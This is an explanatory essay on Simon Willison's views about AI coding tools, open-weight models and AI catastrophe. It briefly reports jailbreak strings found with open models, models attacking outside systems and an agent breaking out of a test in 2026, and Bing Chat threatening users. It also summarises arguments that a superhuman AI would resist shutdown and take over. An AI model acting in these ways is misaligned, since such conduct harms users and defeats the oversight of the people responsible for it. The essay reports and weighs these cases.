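He has also lost his old way of judging other people's software. Good documentation and thorough tests used to show that somebody had taken care, but he can now produce both in half an hour. He would rather know that the author has used the program for a few weeks. Some of his own software fails that standard because he has never used it. He labels such projects "alpha" as a warning.

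### Do the tools make programmers faster?

Most of Willison's evidence for this is his own experience. He describes programmers going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000, and jobs that took 20 minutes when he would have expected two weeks. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, as his unused programs show. His estimates of time saved also depend on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

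A randomised trial in 2025 showed how unreliable such guesses can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on open source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

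Willison responded at the time that the trial mainly showed how long the tools take to learn. That fits what he has said since 2023, and many of the participants were new to the editor they used. But he could explain away almost any bad result by saying that the users hadn't practised enough. A better reply is that the trial used models from before November 2025, when he says the tools became reliable.

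When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the results probably left out the tasks where it helped most. In February 2026 METR said that the tools were probably speeding developers up by then, but that its data was too weak to show by how much. The developers' reluctance suggests that Willison is right about the direction of the change. It doesn't support his larger figures, and the first trial is a good reason not to accept anyone's own estimate, including his.

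### What happens to programmers

In January 2026 Willison predicted that programmers would know within three years whether "the Jevons paradox saves our careers or not." The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power increased demand for it. Willison asked whether cheaper code would increase demand for software in the same way. If code costs a tenth as much to produce, programmers might earn a tenth as much, or customers might want ten times as much software, which he thought would make programmers' skills more valuable.

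That is slightly too optimistic. If the price falls to a tenth of what it was, demand has to rise tenfold just to keep total spending the same. Programmers as a group would then do ten times the work for the same money. They would gain only if demand grew by more than that, and some of the money would go to the companies that sell the AI.

Willison said he was crossing his fingers, and that so far things seemed to be going the right way. One reason for his hope is that many small businesses, such as a local butcher's shop, have never been able to afford custom software. He also doubts that most people will want to build their own software. He said he could fix his own plumbing if he watched enough videos, but would rather hire a plumber.

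In a six-year forecast, he predicted that by January 2032 nobody would be paid just to type code, and that the job would disappear as punching holes in cards did. He still expects software engineering to be "an enormous career", because deciding what to build and getting it right remain hard. He says his own instructions to coding agents would be "moon language" to most people. He said he had almost stopped typing code himself when he made the forecast, so the uncertainty is how quickly everyone else will do the same.

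On Lenny's Podcast, Willison passed on a theory that mid-career engineers may benefit less from AI than beginners or senior engineers. It came from a meeting of engineering managers held by the consultancy Thoughtworks. They thought AI amplifies what senior engineers know and gets beginners started faster, but people in the middle of their careers have already had the beginner's boost and don't yet have the senior engineer's expertise. Willison called this an open question, though the episode page lists it as one of his conclusions.

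In the January 2026 Oxide and Friends episode, Leventhal also suggested calling programmers' dread "Deep Blue", which is also the name of the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Willison defines the term as the "AI induced ennui" of engineers who feel listless because AI can do anything. He described this feeling as a major theme of 2026.

Willison says he is enjoying himself and isn't afraid for his career, but he also says that his special talent was building quick prototypes and that now "Anyone can do what I could do." Running four agents at once leaves him exhausted by 11 in the morning. Some of his friends have finished every side project they had put off for a decade and don't know what to build next.

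### Search, prizes and a browser

In 2022 Willison forecast search engines with language models. They arrived on time, but they weren't always good. In January 2025 he complained that someone had read in Google's AI summaries that Half Moon Bay has a gondola, when there was only a plan for one.

He predicted that an investigation that used LLMs would win a Pulitzer Prize by January 2028. When he made the prediction, *Missing in Chicago*, by City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, had already won a 2024 Pulitzer after its reporters used machine learning to search police misconduct files. They used a purpose-built classifier rather than a chatbot, but their method was much like the one he described.

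He was also late in forecasting that a film made with the help of AI would win an Oscar. In 2025 he cited *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which had a five-person effects team, as a film that had used no AI and showed what a small group could do with better tools. He later learned that it had used AI in a scene with two rocks. He had also predicted that nobody would be surprised when a film that used AI won. Two months after he spoke, *The Brutalist* won three Oscars following a public row over its use of AI to improve the actors' Hungarian.

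In January 2026 he predicted that within three years somebody would build a web browser mostly with AI, and that this wouldn't even be surprising. He chose a browser because it is one of the most complicated programs he could imagine, and an agent could find its mistakes by running large collections of existing tests.

Within three weeks he thought this forecast was too cautious. The company Cursor had used thousands of agents to write a browser of about 1.6 million lines. A programmer annoyed by the hype about it then used a single agent to write a basic browser in three days, in 20,000 lines. It displayed Willison's blog correctly apart from one missing image. Willison raised his forecast to a "production-grade" browser, built by a small team with AI help, by 2029. That is much harder, because a browser for everyday use has to cope with millions of badly written pages and with websites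 that try to attack it.

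## What has he said about open models and AI catastrophe?

Willison likes open models largely because he can run them himself. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in early 2023, and within weeks he had it working on his Mac. That May he joined *No Moat*, an emergency episode of the Latent Space podcast about a leaked memo by Google engineer Luke Sernau. Sernau had concluded "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", meaning that neither company had a lasting advantage over people building on open models.

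Willison was most interested in the part about size. Volunteers were improving small models with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to add to it. These can be a few megabytes, so people can swap them and load several at once. But each set works with only one exact version of a model, so a company that retrains its giant model every three months has to start again. Willison suggested that a five-year-old open model with adjustments from all over the world might beat a new one.

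Two machine transcripts of this conversation differ on what Willison said about the open models that came before LLaMA. In Latent Space's version he says they "weren't very impressive", but in the one he posted under his username, simonw (2023), he says "They were very impressive." Latent Space's version must be right, because he next says that nobody thought those models were equivalent to ChatGPT.

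### Models small enough for a laptop

Willison was measured about how good the small models were. In a press interview quoted in *Thoughts on AI safety in this era of increasingly powerful open source LLMs* (Willison, 2023), he said they weren't as cutting-edge as ChatGPT but "they get the job done". On Latent Space he said none had quite reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. His favourite was Vicuna, a descendant of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He had run a version on his phone, and it produced text crediting him with inventing something he'd never heard of.

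Willison didn't need a local model to know facts. He wanted one that could run searches when needed and read his email and notes, and he thought Vicuna was probably already good enough for that. Running the model locally would keep his email away from AI companies, though it wouldn't protect him from prompt injection. On Newsroom Robots later that year, he similarly argued that reporters could analyse sensitive material on their own machines.

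In January 2025, he told Oxide and Friends that two years earlier his laptop could barely run the first LLaMA, which was a little worse than GPT-3.5. The same laptop, with no extra memory, was now running a model he put in the same class as GPT-4, which was the best hosted model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. He also enjoyed a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that sometimes reasoned in Chinese before answering him in English. In a Latent Space interview looking back at 2024, he said he would be completely happy if models got no smarter, as long as they became cheaper and faster.

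His favourite event of that winter was the Chinese lab DeepSeek releasing the best open-weight model so far on Christmas Day, with no documentation. He was astonished that it had cost only about $5.5 million to train. He didn't mention on air that this figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report. Willison pointed out that the model, at 685 billion parameters, needed data centre hardware. Until then he had mostly talked about open models and local models as the same thing, but the best open models were becoming far too big for a laptop.

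When Cantrill asked where open models would be in six years, Willison said the big problem was "the financial incentive to release an open model". A company could give away a model to make its name, he said, but would eventually want a return on the millions it had spent. He didn't make a forecast.

### The argument with IEEE Spectrum

Willison defended open models most fully in January 2024, when Cantrill and Leventhal invited him to respond to *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*, an article by David Evan Harris in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

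Harris wasn't against open source in general, and wrote that no single entity should be the gatekeeper to a technology this important. But he asked readers to try getting ChatGPT or Claude to design a deadlier coronavirus, or to write inflammatory text messages for swing-state voters. These systems will usually refuse, and if someone finds a jailbreak, the company can fix it or close the person's account. Someone who downloads a model can train it not to refuse and use it in private, and the developer can't find out or take the model back. Harris therefore called such models "unsecured", and wanted developers to stop releasing new ones until they met a list of safety requirements.

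Willison (2024) called the op-ed "very poorly considered". He objected to the word "unsecured", and he also objected to AI companies calling any downloadable model "open source". His main argument was that the technology is too important for a small group of companies to control. He also argued that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses, because researchers can test an open model in ways that a company's website doesn't allow.

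*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper linked from the Oxide and Friends episode page, is a good test of that last claim. It describes how open models were used to find strings of near-gibberish that stopped a model from refusing. The same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. This supports Willison, because outsiders found a flaw that the companies needed to know about and showed that the "secured" models weren't very secure. It also supports Harris, because attackers could use open models in the same way.

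Willison had already accepted much of Harris's premise. On Latent Space, he had said that Vicuna, running on his own laptop, could probably carry out a decent romance scam, that a criminal could use it to run a thousand at once, and that this made him "really nervous". His disagreement with Harris seems to have been about the remedy. He thought leaving the technology to a few companies would be worse.

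A year later Cantrill said the article hadn't aged well. One quiet year is weak evidence for that, as Willison should know from Rehberger's warning about complacency. The events of 2026 are more informative. The models that accidentally attacked outside systems during tests in July belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't let anyone download their best models. These attacks undermine the idea that a model is safe because a company keeps it on its own servers. But Harris's central point is still valid, and it matters more now that the models people can download are much more capable.

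### Kimi K3 and the July letters

Willison recorded another episode of Oxide and Friends on 27 July 2026, the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. In his note about the episode, he wrote that K3 showed open-weight models could "stand toe-to-toe with proprietary frontier ones".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, was more cautious. He agreed that K3 was a very good model, but put it at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Moonshot had run those at maximum effort, where K3 usually used far more text to reach an answer than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in similar tests. He also thought K3 was partly "distilled", meaning Moonshot had trained it on the output of other companies' models.

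Mowshowitz's estimate is more useful because he gives reasons for it, while "toe-to-toe" is a passing phrase in a short note. The practical difference may be small for someone like Willison, who already trusted closed models to write most of his code by January 2026, six months before K3's release. A gap of a few months matters more to a government worried about who has the most powerful model for cyberattacks.

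Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) adds that many of those leading this discussion have a reason to play down open models, because cheap competition threatens the companies that pay for the biggest training runs. It quotes Dean Ball, who supports open models but works at OpenAI, as calling open models "inherently decelerationist". This is close to Sernau's worry about moats.

Sernau was right that open models would stay close behind. But K3 didn't come from the approach that he and Willison found so interesting, which was to build up years of adjustments to small models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as Vicuna, although Latent Space (2026) reported that it uses only about 104 billion of them for each piece of text. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so hardly anyone will run it at home. Most people who want to use K3 will have to pay a company to run it. K3's users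 can change provider more easily than Claude's can, but many will still be sending their data to somebody else.

K3's licence also suggests one answer to Willison's 2025 question about how anyone makes money from open models. A business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. That restriction means K3 isn't open source in the usual sense, and Willison (2026) credited the company for always calling it "open weight" instead.

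The episode's other main subject was a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In a later summary, Willison described it as an attempt to stop the US government from restricting open-weight models on safety grounds. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Willison had made a similar argument about control in 2024. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, since they sell the chips and computing that those models run on.

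Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and published its own position on the day Willison recorded the episode. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks, and authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the US. He wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which the letter defended as a normal technique, but said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

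Willison and the hosts also predicted that the Pope would say something about open models by the end of 2026. Leo XIV had already published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which made the prediction more plausible. Willison thought the encyclical contained some of the clearest writing he had seen on the ethics of AI, but it can't count because it predates the prediction. As of early December, there is no known papal statement on open models since the prediction, so it remains open until the end of the month.

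### The extinction argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a well-known case that AI could kill everyone. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can reliably choose what a system ends up wanting. They say a system far more capable than people would pursue its own goals, take resources that people need to survive, and stop anyone from switching it off.

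Willison has usually treated AI catastrophe as a distraction. On Latent Space in 2023 he divided AI safety into "science fiction scenarios" and people doing bad things with AI, and said the second was much more interesting. He wasn't worried that a model that guesses the next word would break out of his laptop and destroy the world. To do that, he said, a system would need goal setting and many other parts, and the language model would be only "a tiny corner" of it. People were already trying to build such systems on top of language models, which made him slightly nervous, but he didn't think they would get anywhere. He did find it "a little bit alarming" that very senior figures in the field were starting to worry. Co-host swyx named Geoffrey Hinton as an example.

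This prediction about how the technology would develop was wrong, because a language model does most of the work in the agents Willison now uses every day. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, though it was running in a data centre and did not come close to destroying the world. Willison can no longer rely on the argument that language models only predict text, although none of this proves Yudkowsky and Soares right.

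He has taken misbehaving models seriously when they affected real people. In November 2024 he joined Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica for a live conversation called "Bing Chat: Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI", about the weeks in early 2023 when Microsoft's new chatbot insulted and threatened its users. Bing could only talk to people, and the case fits his preference for discussing harms that have already happened.

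### "The doomerism's gone"

In January 2024, Cantrill predicted that talk of AI doom would die out within a year. On Oxide and Friends in January 2025, he judged his prediction fully correct, and Willison agreed that "the doomerism's gone". Willison disagreed only about the people who thought AI was useless and would blow over, whose view he said was "still very strong".

But later in the same episode, Willison chose a "Butlerian jihad" as his six-year dystopia, after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. (The transcript has "but Larry and Jihad".) He imagined that the AI labs build AGI, a system that can do any job a person can. He couldn't see how the economy would function after that, or how people would be happy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested paying everyone a basic income, which Willison called a joke in a country that "can't even do universal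 healthcare". He expected civil unrest, with people setting the computers on fire.

When Cantrill asked whether he really thought the labs would reach AGI, Willison said "not really". He was predicting only that if AGI arrives by January 2031, it will go very badly. In his dystopia, unlike Yudkowsky's, the AI does exactly what its owners want, which is to save them from paying wages. Willison said he had no interest in AI that replaces people and was "all about the tools".

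He didn't have much confidence in the people who would be in charge, either. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days, a crisis Willison discussed on Newsroom Robots soon afterwards. In 2025 he joked that the board's only job was to notice when OpenAI had reached AGI and then click a button that made everyone's investments worthless. He also said Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after failing to get Altman fired "a year before" the board tried, but they founded Anthropic in 2021, so the gap was closer to three years. He expected OpenAI to be "greatly diminished" by January 2028 because it kept losing its best researchers. With a year to go, it is still one of the leading labs.

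On the January 2026 episode of Oxide and Friends, Cantrill mocked the extinction argument and Willison joked about Yudkowsky as an author of fan fiction. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story has no bearing on whether the argument is right. Steve Klabnik was more useful because he made a prediction that people can check, that AI would not cause the total collapse of economies and governments by 2032.

Talk of AI catastrophe returned within months. On 28 July 2026, the day after Willison recorded his episode about open models, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. By Willison's count it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman,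 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training models from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026).

These people include leaders of the field and are hardly a fringe, though they could all be mistaken, and someone can want a slowdown without expecting extinction. In January 2025, Willison and Cantrill saw at most a lull in public interest.

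Willison's tone has changed too, at least in writing. In his August summary of the letters, he explained the concern about AI speeding up AI research and gave examples of it happening: Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with Claude Code, and Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a tiny model built like itself. "You can see why people are taking that risk more seriously right now," he wrote. He had said nothing like this on Oxide and Friends in January 2025.

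Cantrill hasn't changed his mind. In September Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic, wrote that many researchers there believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Cantrill replied in an essay, *The contagion of fear*. Willison shared it along with part of what Cantrill had said on the July episode: "can we please have a biologist weigh in on this?" Cantrill objects that people who know a lot about AI are using the public's trust to make claims about bioweapons and power grids, which they know much less about.

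That is a fair demand of anyone who names a specific weapon. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that people can't predict how a much smarter opponent would win, just as a beginner can't predict which moves a chess champion will use to beat them. However, this reply makes their argument very hard to test. In his post, Willison summarises Cantrill sympathetically but doesn't give his own estimate of the danger.
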